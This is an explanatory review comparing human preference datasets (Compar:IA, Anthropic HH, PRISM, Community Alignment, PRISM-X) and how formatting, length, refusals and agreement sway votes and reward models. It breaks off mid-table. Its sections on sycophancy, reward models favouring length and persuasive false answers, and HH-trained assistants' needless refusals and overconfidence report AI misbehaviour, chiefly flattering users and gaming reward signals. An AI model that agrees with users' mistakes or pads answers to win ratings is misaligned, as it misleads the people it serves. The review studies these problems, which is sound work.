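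Leaving out the chatbots' strengths raises the log-odds weight from 0.10 to 0.26. This suggests roughly how much the same omission could inflate Movva and colleagues' formatting effect in Chatbot Arena.

Limiting outliers by capping each gap at the 1st and 99th percentiles raises the formatting-only estimate from +19.0% to +22.3%. This is possibly because the fiftieth extra bold passage helps an answer less than the first, so a few pairs with very large gaps lower the uncapped estimate.

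The +27.0% estimate is better for predicting the winner from bold text alone. The +11.0% estimate is closer to the effect of adding bold text to an otherwise unchanged answer, but the regression leaves out correctness and many other ways the answers could differ.

The effects of formatting also depend on the choice of chatbots. Zilinskas and colleagues divided the chatbots into three tiers by rating and analyzed votes between chatbots in the same tier. Bold text raises a response's odds of winning by 20.3% per SD in the bottom tier and by 13.5% in the top one. Lists raise the odds by 13.8% in the bottom tier but lower them by 5.4% in the top one. The researchers give no margins of error, so this reversal may be chance. If it is real, votes in an arena with only the best chatbots would show a dislike of lists. How the site pairs the chatbots seems to matter less. With random pairs alone, the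 effect of bold text in the full regression is +12.4% instead of +11.0%.

### Length and vocabulary

In the full regression, an answer that is one standard deviation longer has 8.3% higher odds of winning. The effect of vocabulary variety is twice as large, at 16.8%. The researchers measure variety by sliding a 50-word window along the answer, calculating the share of distinct words in each window and averaging the shares. A 50-word passage with 40 distinct words scores 0.8.

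The window is necessary because common words recur, so a longer text has a smaller share of different words even if the author's vocabulary is rich. The windowed measure is almost unrelated to length in the French data (a correlation of 0.05). Its effect is still +11.7% when the researchers ignore function words such as articles and prepositions, and +13.3% when they ignore capitalised words, a rough way to exclude names. They avoid calling it richness of vocabulary because an answer full of specific technical terms also scores high, so voters may simply like specific answers.

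The 8.3% effect for length in the full regression doesn't show that French voters care less about length than about bold text. That regression also includes the share of different words in the whole answer, which has an effect of −26.3%. This share falls as answers get longer, so it accounts for part of the association between length and winning. In a regression with length and the formatting attributes but without the language measures, length had the largest weight.

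The effect of length also depends on how long the answers already are. The median answer has 691 tokens. When Zilinskas and colleagues split the votes by answer length, one SD more length raised the odds by 44.6% among the shorter answers and by only 6.3% among the longer ones, a sixfold difference in log-odds. This makes sense if a short answer often lacks something the user wanted, while a long one usually contains it. Vocabulary variety shows the opposite pattern, raising the odds by 4.5% among short answers and 16.5% among long ones.

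Length should therefore have a larger weight in a dataset of short chatbot answers than in a dataset of long ones, even with the same raters. In Chatbot Arena, answers grew longer between 2024 and 2025, and the gaps in length widened. The wider gaps alone would raise the weight of length per SD, but if voters there resemble the French ones, each extra token also became less valuable, which would push the weight back down.

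### Single questions and longer conversations

At the time of the vote, 88.7% of the French conversations had one question and its two answers. The other 11.3%, about 15,500, had at least two turns. Zilinskas and colleagues fitted one regression that let every formatting weight differ between the two groups.

| Attribute | One turn | Two or more turns | Is the difference significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
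| Bold text | +30.1% | +7.4% | Yes |
| Headers | +11.1% | +6.8% | Yes |
| Lists | +9.0% | +7.8% | No |
| Code blocks | +5.0% | +0.8% | Yes |
| Emoji | +2.4% | +6.0% | Yes |

Bold text loses about three quarters of its effect in longer conversations. Controlling for response length and language makes the effect smaller in both shorter and longer conversations, but it still falls by a similar proportion, from +15.8% to +3.1%. The effect of response length falls from +10.9% to +7.7% and that of vocabulary variety from +16.2% to +13.7%, but either change could be due to chance.

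Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that formatting helps voters find their way around an answer when they know little else about the chatbots. After several turns, voters have also seen how well each chatbot follows instructions and responds to corrections, so bold text may influence them less. The idea comes from research on teaching materials, including a meta-analysis by Schneider and colleagues (2018) of 103 studies, which found that visual cues help people learn. The meta-analysis came closest to testing the idea when it checked whether the benefit depended on how much learners already knew, and it found that it did not. Zilinskas and colleagues propose an experiment that randomly adds or removes formatting while keeping the content the same. If they are right, changing the formatting should change more votes after one turn than after several.

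The way the researchers count bold passages may explain part of the drop. They add up the passages from all the answers before the vote, and ten extra passages are easier to notice in one answer than across five. If voters respond to the proportion of bold text, its weight per passage will fall in longer conversations even if their tastes stay the same. But list items and tokens are also totals, and their weights fall much less, so the counting method can't be the whole explanation.

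Short and long conversations may also have different voters, or the same voters with different needs. Users decide whether to continue, perhaps because the first answers disappointed them or because the task needed several steps. The subject of the conversation explains little of the difference. When the researchers let the formatting weights vary by subject as well, the gap in the weight on bold text between short and long conversations was unchanged.

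A single weight for all votes can differ from the average of the two groups' weights. For bold text, averaging the groups' log-odds in proportion to their votes gives about +27%, but the comparable regression with a single weight gives +22.3%. This is probably because pairs with large gaps influence a regression more than pairs with small ones. Longer conversations contain more text, so they probably have larger gaps and therefore more influence than their 11.3% share of the votes.

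### Tasks and subjects

Zilinskas and colleagues used French keywords to sort the opening prompts into ten types of task, then fitted the formatting regression separately for each type except a mixed "other" category. An asterisk means the 95% interval excludes zero.

| Task | Votes | Bold text | Code blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 44,870 | +26.7%* | −1.0% |
| Writing | 12,587 | +15.1%* | −6.1%* |
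| Coding | 9,749 | +28.1%* | +13.1%* |
| Ideas | 4,408 | +19.1%* | +6.4% |
| Lists and tables | 2,956 | +7.8% | +16.8%* |
| Summaries | 2,943 | +34.7%* | −4.5% |
| Advice | 2,618 | +38.9%* | −1.5% |
| Translation | 2,451 | −11.8% | +23.2%* |
| Mathematics | 1,472 | +16.3% | +10.3% |

Bold text has a positive effect in eight of the nine groups. The exception is translation, where users presumably want only the translated text, but the interval there includes zero. Code blocks help in coding and hurt in writing. Across all tasks their effect is +0.8%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The overall effect may well be this small because voters like code blocks for some tasks and dislike them for others.

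The researchers call this analysis exploratory. Nobody has checked how accurately the keywords identify tasks, and about a third of prompts ended up in "other". A keyword rule could easily miss a coding request such as "my program keeps crashing", which contains no instruction to write code. Misplaced prompts usually make the groups look more alike than they are, so the real differences between tasks could be larger.

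The researchers also didn't correct the intervals for multiple comparisons. They estimated 45 formatting weights, five for each of nine tasks. If formatting had no effect anywhere, about two of the 45 intervals would exclude zero by chance. Seventeen do, so chance can't explain the whole pattern, but it could explain any one of the 17 results. The −6.1% for code blocks in writing tasks, for example, needs confirmation from other votes.

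With these figures one can estimate how a different mix of tasks would change the average weight. The calculation uses log-odds, because percentages don't average correctly. The effects of code blocks are ln(1.131) = 0.123 in coding and ln(0.939) = −0.063 in writing. In a dataset of 80% writing and 20% coding, the average is

0.8 × (−0.063) + 0.2 × 0.123 = −0.026,

which corresponds to 2.5% lower odds of winning. With 20% writing and 80% coding, the average is 0.086, or about 9% higher odds. The sign changes when coding makes up about a third of the prompts. Two datasets could thus disagree about whether people like code blocks, although everyone in both judges code in the same way and essays in the same way.

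Reweighting tasks can reverse the sign of an average effect only if the sign differs between tasks. Bold text has a positive effect in both tasks, so its average stays positive. The same calculation gives about +18% for the mostly writing dataset and +25% for the mostly coding one.

This rough calculation assumes that the weights within each task stay the same when the prompts come from another dataset, with other users and chatbots. It also treats one SD as the same gap in both tasks, although answers to coding questions probably differ much more in their number of code blocks than essays do. Because of that difference, a regression on the mixed data would probably be closer to the coding result than the shares of votes imply.

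The researchers grouped conversations by subject, using topic labels assigned by a language model. Bold text has a positive effect in all 14 subjects they analysed, from +15.0% in education to +63.7% in politics and government. Most of the smaller subjects have wide margins of error, and the researchers advise against reading much into the order of the subjects.

If the figure for education is about right, the average effect of bold text could fall as the arena grows. Pix, a national platform for learning digital skills, has added Compar:IA to its AI course, and Termignon and colleagues expect more than 1.5 million students to use the arena through it in 2026. More prompts about schoolwork would lower the average even if nobody's preferences changed. The students' preferences may also differ from those of earlier visitors.

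### Why the French and international weights can't be compared directly

Length raises the odds of winning by 8.3% per SD in the full French regression, while LMSYS's weight for length in Chatbot Arena corresponds to 28%. LMSYS scales each length gap relative to the answers' combined length and the French study doesn't, so these figures don't show that international voters like long answers three times as much.

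No fixed factor converts one weight into the other, because the ratio between their units varies between pairs of answers. The effect of length among short French answers suggests that LMSYS's scale fits voters' behaviour better, since it counts the same difference in tokens for more when both answers are short.

The order of the weights is somewhat easier to compare, as long as the regressions contain similar attributes. Length has the largest weight in Chatbot Arena when LMSYS controls for length and Markdown together, and in Compar:IA when the regression includes length and formatting but not language. When the regressions include only formatting, the order differs between the arenas. Lists have the largest weight in Chatbot Arena, while bold text has the largest in Compar:IA, where lists also have a smaller weight than headers.

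The disagreement about lists and bold text could still come from the different scales used to measure formatting. LMSYS's weights mostly reflect whether an answer has any formatting of a given kind, while Compar:IA's also reflect how much it has. LMSYS published its votes and code, so someone could apply Compar:IA's method to them and check whether the two arenas still rank lists and bold text differently.

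### Adjusted rankings and capability benchmarks

If voters reward formatting unrelated to quality, a ranking that controls for formatting should agree better with tests of what chatbots can do. To check this, Zilinskas and colleagues compared the order of the chatbots on each of seven benchmarks with three Compar:IA rankings: the raw one, one that controls for formatting, and one that also controls for length and language. A rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings have the same order, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

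The broadest benchmark is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests and covers 38 of the arena's chatbots. Its correlation with the raw ranking is 0.717. Controlling for formatting lowers the correlation to 0.703, and also controlling for length and language lowers it to 0.635. Controlling for formatting lowers the correlation on the other six benchmarks too. However, the interval for the change includes zero in every case, and the seven results are not independent because the benchmarks have many chatbots in common.

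The full version of the adjustment moves 36 of the 116 chatbots by at least ten places. On the arena's public leaderboard on 27 July 2026, controlling for style moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th. Many people would find the new order more believable, partly because other rankings have shaped their expectations. Neither chatbot was among the 38 in the comparison with the Epoch index, so that comparison doesn't test whether these two moves were improvements.

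The adjustment didn't help, possibly because better chatbots also format their answers more. A chatbot's average use of formatting has a correlation of 0.60 with its raw rating. If some of that formatting makes answers clearer, or if capable chatbots just happen to use more bold text, controlling for formatting removes useful information about quality along with any bias. The benchmarks may also be the wrong test, since several cover coding, mathematics or difficult scientific questions, while most people on Compar:IA ask for other things.

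The operators tried to serve every chatbot under the same conditions, but according to Termignon and colleagues, openly available models first ran without a system prompt (standing instructions that shape a chatbot's answers), while commercial models usually came with one. The operators later made their policy more consistent. The regression assigns each chatbot a single strength, which can't reflect such a change. If the new instructions made a chatbot both better and more heavily formatted, the regression would count some of the improvement as an effect of formatting.

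In its leaderboard notes, compar:IA warns that the ranking reflects users' preferences, not whether answers are true. The correlation of 0.717 means French voters tend to prefer chatbots that do well on benchmarks. It doesn't measure how much a correct answer raises the chance of winning a particular vote, because the data don't record which answers were correct.

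## Anthropic HH: paid crowdworkers judging helpfulness and harmlessness

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbots, created the 2022 dataset HH ("helpful and harmless") by paying people to choose between answers and telling them what to look for. Visitors to Chatbot Arena and Compar:IA, by contrast, vote without pay and decide for themselves what makes an answer better. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic collected the HH data, which several later studies have analysed.

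### The workers and their instructions

The researchers recruited US workers with the "Masters" qualification on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and freelancers on Upwork. To decide which Mechanical Turk workers to keep, they read the conversations of the roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data by then. They kept those who wrote varied and sophisticated messages, guessing that good writers would also be good judges. They didn't select anyone for the quality of their choices. When they later compared about 320 of the workers' choices with their own, the two agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

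A few dozen people made most of the choices in HH, unlike in SEAL Showdown, so their personal tastes strongly affect the results. The usual margin of error doesn't account for the possibility that another few dozen people might have chosen differently.

The researchers aimed to pay everyone well above California's minimum wage. But they paid Mechanical Turk workers by the task, which rewards speed, and those workers supplied about 80% of the data.

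A worker wrote a message, saw two answers, picked one and continued the conversation from there, which gave about four comparisons per conversation. In the helpfulness part, workers asked for help with any text-only task and picked the more helpful and honest answer. The instructions warned them against answers with needless questions, idle chatter or invented facts. Workers often preferred answers with broken links, even though the instructions told them to distrust web links.

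In the harmlessness part, workers tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful (red-teaming) and picked the *more harmful* of the two answers. In training, the other answer counts as the better one.

Workers also marked how strong each preference was. The researchers discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally, so HH has no ties and few near-ties. Its attribute weights are probably somewhat larger as a result.

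Nearly all the answers came from language models with 52 billion parameters, in three stages.

| Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| An initial model, trained to imitate a helpful assistant | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The same model, with a reward model picking the best of several drafts (usually 16) | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models trained on the workers' earlier choices, updated about weekly | 22,000 | 0 |

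In almost all of the 86,000 comparisons from the initial model, both answers came from that model. Model strength therefore cancels out, and a regression on these comparisons doesn't need to control for it the way a regression on arena data does.

Workers' choices became harder to predict as the answers improved. The final reward model correctly predicted the workers' choice in 74% of test comparisons from the initial model, 70% of those with selected drafts and 67% of those from the later models. According to Bai and colleagues, good answers are harder to tell apart. The weight workers gave to each attribute may therefore have changed between stages, although the group of workers also changed during the project.

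### Why one weight for refusals is misleading

Suppose that refusals win 26.9% of the time in the helpfulness part and 73.1% in the harmlessness part (log-odds of −1 and +1). Suppose also that exactly one of the two answers is a refusal in 5% of helpfulness comparisons and 20% of harmlessness comparisons. Refusals would then win 54.6% of these comparisons in the whole dataset and 63.5% in the data from the initial model alone, where harmlessness comparisons make up a larger share. Neither figure describes how workers treat refusals in either part, and the two figures differ only because the proportions of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons differ.

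These numbers are invented, but Bai and colleagues found the same conflict in real data. When they trained reward models on only the helpfulness part or only the harmlessness part and tested them on the other, the models did much worse than chance. A reward model trained only on helpfulness probably favours the answer that does what the user asks, and that answer usually loses in the harmlessness part.

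Large reward models trained on both parts did well on both. Bai and colleagues suggest that they may first separate reasonable requests from harmful ones. A regression could similarly give refusals different weights for ordinary and harmful requests. This would fit the instructions, which told workers in the helpfulness part that the assistant should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests.

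Even within the harmlessness data, workers only picked the less harmful of two answers, and few answers are less harmful than "I can't answer that", so a positive weight for refusals wouldn't show that workers liked them. Each conversation also continued from the more harmful answer, so after the first turn the data contain few thoughtful replies to dangerous requests. Bai and colleagues think this is partly why their early assistants urged users to seek therapy at any sign of displeasure.

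### Agreement with the user and truthfulness

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used HH to study why chatbots flatter their users or agree with their mistakes. They drew 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part only, which avoids mixing choices made under opposite instructions. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, politeness, concision and agreement with the user's views. A single regression then predicted the workers' choices from all the features. It had no separate term for length, and it used a statistical assumption that pulls small effects towards zero.

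No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%. On Movva and colleagues' scale, this would be about 12 points. Truthfulness and agreement with the user's views both raised the chance of winning. Agreement remained one of the strongest predictors when the researchers left out a sixth of the data or one of the other features, though in some of these checks an authoritative tone predicted wins better.

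Agreement's high rank is less certain than its positive sign. The researchers measured agreement with stated views and with implied views separately, but the regression couldn't reliably distinguish their effects, so they reported the combined effect. They didn't combine the effects of other closely related features, such as "funny" and "entertaining", so the ranking compares a combination of two features with single features.

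The regression also doesn't show what people choose when an answer can't be both truthful and agreeable. To test this, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. New crowdworkers, who had no internet access, chose between an answer that convincingly agreed with the user and one that explained the mistake. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot.

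The researchers gave the same answers to the reward model for Claude 2, whose training data included HH comparisons. It usually rated the explained correction higher too, but for the hardest misconceptions it rated the false answer higher 45% of the time. When the correction came without an explanation, it rated the false answer higher for 95% of all the misconceptions, so the explanation made a large difference. But the researchers had used a reward model to select each false answer from 4,096 drafts, and ordinary preference data would rarely contain false answers that persuasive.

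In the main regression, the 23 features predicted 71.3% of choices in new comparisons, close to the roughly 72% predicted by a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Movva and colleagues' features fell far short of a reward model on HH. The two teams used different samples and measures of accuracy, but the results probably differ mainly because the features measured different things. In the earlier study, GPT-4 read the whole conversation and judged qualities such as relevance and informativeness, which comes close to asking it which answer is better. Movva and colleagues' features came only from differences between the answers' embeddings. The earlier study's high accuracy is therefore weak evidence that style explains the workers' choices.

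### Length in reward models

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined how strongly reward models favour long answers. Its main experiment related to HH used RLCD, a dataset with HH's requests but not its answers or human choices. A language model wrote both answers to each request. For one of them it was instructed, for example, to be unhelpful, and that answer was automatically labelled the worse one.

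The longer answer won 63.1% of these artificial comparisons. The researchers trained a reward model on them and used it to score eight answers to each prompt. The correlation between score and length was 0.67, so length accounted for roughly 45% of the variation in scores (0.67² ≈ 0.45). They then trained a chatbot to produce higher-scoring answers, but only 27% of its improvement remained in comparisons between answers of similar length.

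In a smaller experiment, Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness data, which does come from human choices. The correlation between length and reward was about −0.3, so shorter answers tended to score higher, and length accounted for roughly 9% of the variation in scores. They point out that a short answer, such as a refusal, is often harmless. The length effect has opposite signs in the two experiments, but the labels also come from different sources, and neither experiment measures how much length matters in HH's helpfulness comparisons.

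A reward model can also exaggerate the raters' preference for longer answers. In WebGPT, a dataset of human choices between long answers to questions, raters chose the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, but the correlation between reward and length was 0.72. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the reward models learned little from most comparisons and relied on a few easy ones in which raters chose the longer answer. A correlation of 0.67 or 0.72 therefore doesn't reliably show how much the raters cared about length.

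### Uncertainty, clarifying questions and harmful requests

Movva and colleagues, in an analysis first released in October 2025, avoid part of this problem by estimating effects on the human choices themselves, with length held equal. They highlight three attributes in HH.

| Attribute | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gives direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions | +7 points | 24% |
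| Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 points | 23% |
| Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 points | 9% |

Chatbot Arena's voters, by contrast, voted against refusals. This reversal doesn't show that paid workers and arena visitors have different values, because HH's red-teamers had to identify the more harmful answer whether or not they would have enjoyed reading it.

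The instructions given to crowdworkers may also explain some of the preference for direct advice. In one example, Anthropic criticised an assistant for asking for a description of the pets when a user wanted advice on introducing a new dog to a cat. The penalty for uncertainty is harder to explain this way, because Anthropic praised appropriate humility in the same instructions and wanted the assistant to be even humbler about sensitive questions.

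Movva and colleagues warn that a chatbot trained on HH might learn to avoid expressing any uncertainty, when it should only learn to help where it can. The attribute includes both evasive answers and honest admissions of ignorance, and a reward model may penalise both. They also cite Zhou and colleagues (2024), who found that training on HH makes models more overconfident.

Bai and colleagues had already seen signs of this in their reward models. On a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, a reward model picked the better answer 86% of the time. In its three confident mistakes, it preferred a polished but misleading answer to an admission of ignorance. In the worst case, it strongly preferred a subtly wrong explanation of US presidential elections to an answer whose writer admitted not knowing and suggested Google. People had written both answers, so the answers may have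 differed too much from the training data for a fair test. Training on HH didn't simply teach large models to bluff, since it also improved their scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

How much workers penalize uncertainty should also depend on which models wrote the answers. Workers who care only about correctness will rarely choose "I don't know" if the confident answer is usually right, but will choose it more often if the confident answer is usually invented and they notice. The −14 points therefore reflect one generation of models and what workers could detect in their answers. Movva and colleagues also give one figure for the whole dataset, so if the penalty differs between the helpfulness and harmlessness parts, the figure depends on the share of each.

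### What HH can show about formatting

HH's answers are much older than those in the arenas. In one sample answer printed by Bai and colleagues, their trained model responds to a request for help with losing weight fast in a single paragraph of four sentences. Chatbot Arena's answers from 2025 used bold text heavily. If HH's answers rarely contain headings or bold text, its workers had few chances to show whether they liked this formatting.

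None of the three highlighted attributes concerns formatting, but this is weak evidence about formatting's effect in HH, because Movva and colleagues chose them as interesting examples. When they compare attributes across datasets, they leave out any that occurs in fewer than 5% of a dataset's pairs, which may exclude formatting in HH. Sharma and colleagues' feature "structured" doesn't isolate formatting, since GPT-4 judged whether an answer was clearly and logically organised, which an answer can be without Markdown.

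Even if the answers differed in their use of lists in only 2% of the 118,000 helpfulness comparisons, those 2,360 pairs would be enough to estimate how often the answer with more lists wins to within about two percentage points. The estimate would apply to the occasional list in a short answer and might not hold for the heavily formatted answers of 2025. Anthropic has published the helpfulness data, so anyone could count the pairs that differ this way.

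## PRISM and Community Alignment: similar instructions, different sets of answers

Anthropic's crowdworkers could judge only the answers that its 2022 models gave. Keeping the instructions the same and changing the answers would show how much the choice of answers matters. Comparing PRISM with Community Alignment comes fairly close to this. Both recruited raters from several countries, and according to Movva and colleagues, both gave them exactly the same instruction for starting conversations about values. But PRISM took its answers from 21 models, while Community Alignment had one model write four deliberately different answers.

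### How PRISM collected its ratings

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They used Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants, and paid £9 an hour. They matched their UK and US samples to census data on age, gender and ethnicity, but the whole group still contains too many white, Western and educated people to represent the world.

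PRISM's participants first filled in a survey about themselves and what they wanted from AI. They then held six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something that mattered to them or reflected their values, and two about something controversial in their community. PRISM deliberately didn't define a good answer.

Up to four of the 21 models answered each opening prompt. Participants rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100, which participants did not see. The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation alone, giving two answers at each later turn. These two answers were more alike than the opening answers, and their scores were closer together.

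Movva and colleagues estimated attribute weights by comparing only the best and worst answers in each turn. Leaving out the middling answers probably makes the weights larger than they would be if every pair counted. It also reduces the influence of the 21 models. Only 8,011 of PRISM's 27,172 turns open a conversation, so about 70% of these comparisons are probably between two answers from the same model.

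### How Community Alignment made its answers differ

Community Alignment grew out of a study of 15,000 people in five countries. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) found that people's preferences varied substantially more than the answers of 21 leading models.

Such similar answers could leave raters without a choice between values. Suppose, for example, that a model gives secular advice 95% of the time and religious advice 5% of the time. If it writes four answers independently, all four will be secular in 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% of cases. A rater who wants religious advice then has to choose on some other basis, such as tone or length.

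As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which once one answer takes a position, the others become less likely to take it. They prompted a single model to write four answers reflecting diverse values, and annotators picked the best one. The published dataset has 233,319 comparisons, of which 63% are in French, Italian, Hindi or Portuguese, according to Meta's *community alignment dataset* page. Movva and colleagues removed the non-English conversations, so their weights describe only the English part.

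The two datasets are less alike than their shared instruction suggests. Annotators wrote the opening prompt in only about 27% of Community Alignment's conversations, so an instruction about what to discuss almost certainly didn't apply to the rest. In PRISM, only two of each participant's six conversations had to be about values. The topics also differ. Several attributes in PRISM concern abortion, religion or the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, whereas the Community Alignment prompts that Movva and colleagues print include requests for help building a website or choosing an outfit for a formal event.

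### What raters could and did prefer

PRISM's answers differ mostly in tone and engagement, while Community Alignment's differ mostly in topics and values. The table shows some of the attributes that Movva and colleagues found to have the largest or most informative effects with length held constant.

| Dataset | Attribute of the answer | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Informative, several sentences long, instead of a refusal or brief acknowledgement | +44 points | 23% |
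| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone without partisan language | +9 | 10% |
| PRISM | Definitive opinions instead of neutrality | −8 | 22% |
| PRISM | Uncertainty instead of an answer | −10 | 12% |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Practical suggestions instead of ethical or social critique | +36 | 24% |
| Community Alignment | Traditional, cautious choices | +17 | 20% |
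| Community Alignment | Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −25 | 27% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasis on sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Community Alignment | Paragraphs instead of lists | −48 | 16% |

In Community Alignment, an answer in paragraphs wins about 26% of the time against one with lists. In PRISM, an answer that declines to give an opinion wins about 43% of the time.

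Hardly any of these attributes appear in both halves of the table, and Movva and colleagues think this is mostly due to how the two teams generated the answers. Results from reward models trained on the two datasets support this explanation. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) examined which properties of a pair of answers help or hinder a reward model's prediction. In PRISM, the most important property, apart from the size of the rater's preference, was which models had written the answers. In Community Alignment, where one model wrote every answer, the differences were subtler and often concerned formatting or topic. Disclaimers and other signs of reluctance differed so rarely between that model's answers that the researchers couldn't reliably estimate their influence.

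But the prompts must explain part of the contrast. A chatbot has more reason to refuse a question about abortion than one about outfits, whoever trained it. Separating the two explanations would require giving PRISM's prompts to Community Alignment's model, or Community Alignment's prompts to PRISM's models.

Because Movva and colleagues don't control for model strength, some of PRISM's −14 points may reflect the general quality of the models that often declined to give opinions. This can't happen in Community Alignment, where both answers always come from the same model.

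In PRISM, two similar descriptions of neutrality have opposite effects. A neutral, formal tone gains 9 points, but an attribute that Movva and colleagues' language model described as avoiding personal opinions in a neutral, informational tone loses 8. Perhaps the neutral answers in one group of pairs competed with inflammatory ones, and those in the other group with answers that took the position the participant had asked for. Movva and colleagues conclude that PRISM's participants wanted the model to respond, but with balance. The weights in the table fit this reading, although someone who saw only one of the two attributes could easily report that people like or dislike neutrality in general.

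Movva and colleagues doubt that Community Alignment's −34 points for sustainability mean its annotators don't care about the environment, because 75% of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. They looked at the pairs and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the user's request. For example, when a user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, the annotator chose an answer that suggested a black tuxedo over one that put sustainability first and recommended renting or buying second-hand.

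Irrelevance may not be the whole explanation. The weight of sustainability differs significantly between political groups and between countries, which would be odd if annotators disliked the subject only because it was irrelevant to the question. Movva and colleagues don't report which groups disliked it more.

The same problem may affect other weights in Community Alignment, such as those for emphasising community ties (−20 points) and technology (−19). A model that has to express four sets of values will probably slant some answers towards a value nobody asked about, and annotators may choose the answer without a slant. If so, a method meant to reveal differences in values partly measured relevance. The +17 for traditional, cautious choices is harder to explain this way, because there annotators prefer the slanted answer.

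### Length limits and formatting

Kirk and colleagues told all of PRISM's models to answer in at most 50 words, partly to stop length from influencing the ratings. An answer of that length is about three sentences, which leaves little to organise with headings or bold text, and none of the 23 attributes that Movva and colleagues found in PRISM concerns either. The closest attribute is giving a single general answer without lists or steps, which gains 5 points in PRISM, whereas writing in paragraphs loses 48 points in Community Alignment. This reversal would make sense if lists help people find their way through a long answer but only break up a short one.

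The interface may also have affected the results. Participants used a custom-built website, and Kirk and colleagues don't say in their main description whether it displayed Markdown as formatted text. A weight near zero for bold text in PRISM would therefore be weak evidence that participants were indifferent to it.

In Community Alignment, length hardly predicts which answer people choose. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, checked 66,540 of the dataset's comparisons and found that the answer with more words won 50.8% of the time and the one with more characters 49.6%. This may be because a single model wrote all four answers at similar lengths, so the longer one often had only a few more words. The test counts such a pair the same as one with a large gap.

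### What people said they valued

Unlike most preference datasets, PRISM records what participants said mattered to them both before and after they used the chatbots. In the survey, they rated how important it was for an AI model to have attributes such as being factual, fluent, helpful, creative and safe. After each conversation, they rated how well their favourite model from the opening turn had done on the same attributes, and how much each attribute had mattered in choosing it.

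Before the conversations, most people agreed about the more objective attributes. Ratings of factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89 out of 100, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. People disagreed much more about whether a model should share their values, where the average rating was 54 and the standard deviation was 26.

The priorities people stated in the survey correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for their choices. Except for safety, those reasons correlated strongly with how well people thought the model had done. For example, people who found an answer well written tended to say that good writing had been important in choosing it, whether or not they had cared much about writing in the survey.

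Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversations, the models or the design of the task may have weakened the link with the survey. The link could also be weak because nearly everybody gives factuality a score close to 90, which would leave little variation to correlate with anything. Or people who care most about facts could be choosing by tone because all four answers are accurate. The weak correlation therefore doesn't show that people misreport their values.

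The reasons aren't attribute weights either, since people scored them only for the model they had chosen, and most scores were close to 100. In Community Alignment, some annotators explained their choices in writing. Movva and colleagues had a language model compare 5,000 of these explanations with the attributes their method had found in the same pairs. About 60% mentioned at least one of the pair's four attributes, compared with 33% for four attributes chosen at random from the rest. The comparison ignored whether the annotator liked or disliked the attribute, so it supports the choice of attributes but not the signs or sizes of their weights.

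### PRISM-X: the same people with new answers

In September 2025, 530 PRISM participants returned for a second experiment. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had trained two new versions of Llama 3.1, a small model from Meta, on the 2023 ratings. One version learned from everybody's ratings together, and the other also learned a short numerical profile of each participant. Participants compared both versions with the original Llama and with a Llama model that received a written description of the participant. They didn't know which model was which. They picked the best of four opening answers, talked to all four models, and then ranked and rated the conversations.

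| Model | Share of opening choices | Average length of opening answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on PRISM, with personal profiles | 31.8% | about 355 characters |
| Trained on PRISM, pooled | 28.5% | about 355 characters |
| Original Llama | 22.0% | 306 characters |
| Llama with a written description of the user | 17.7% | 262 characters |

Preferences from 2023 therefore still helped to predict what the same people chose two years later. The trained models' advantage was just as large in conversations about emotional wellbeing, a subject PRISM had not set. Over those two years, the share of participants who used chatbots daily rose from 5% to 32%, but 92% still agreed with the description of ideal AI behaviour they had written in 2023.

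However, the ranking of the models matches the length of their answers. Each extra 100 characters, or about 17 words, multiplied an opening answer's odds of being chosen by 1.57, so an answer 100 characters longer than an otherwise equal one would win 61% of the time. This large effect fits the French data from Compar:IA, where extra length helped most when the answers were short.

When the regression controlled for length, the version with personal profiles still beat the original Llama on opening choices, final rankings and ratings. The pooled version lost considerably more of its advantage, and the penalty for the model with a written description was no longer significant in choices or rankings. So the models had partly learned from PRISM to write more, even though the 50-word limit was meant to keep length from affecting the ratings. Participants could still prefer a 50-word answer to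 a bare "yes", and a bare "yes" loses 32 points in Movva and colleagues' analysis.

Kirk and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 score each conversation from 1 to 10 on four traits. One regression predicted participants' 0-to-100 ratings from the four traits and length. Multiplying a trait's weight by the difference in that trait between the trained and untrained models roughly estimates how much it contributed to the trained models' higher ratings.

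| Trait | Rating points per point of the trait | Extra score of the trained models | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific, tailored content | 4.88 | +0.46 | 2.2 |
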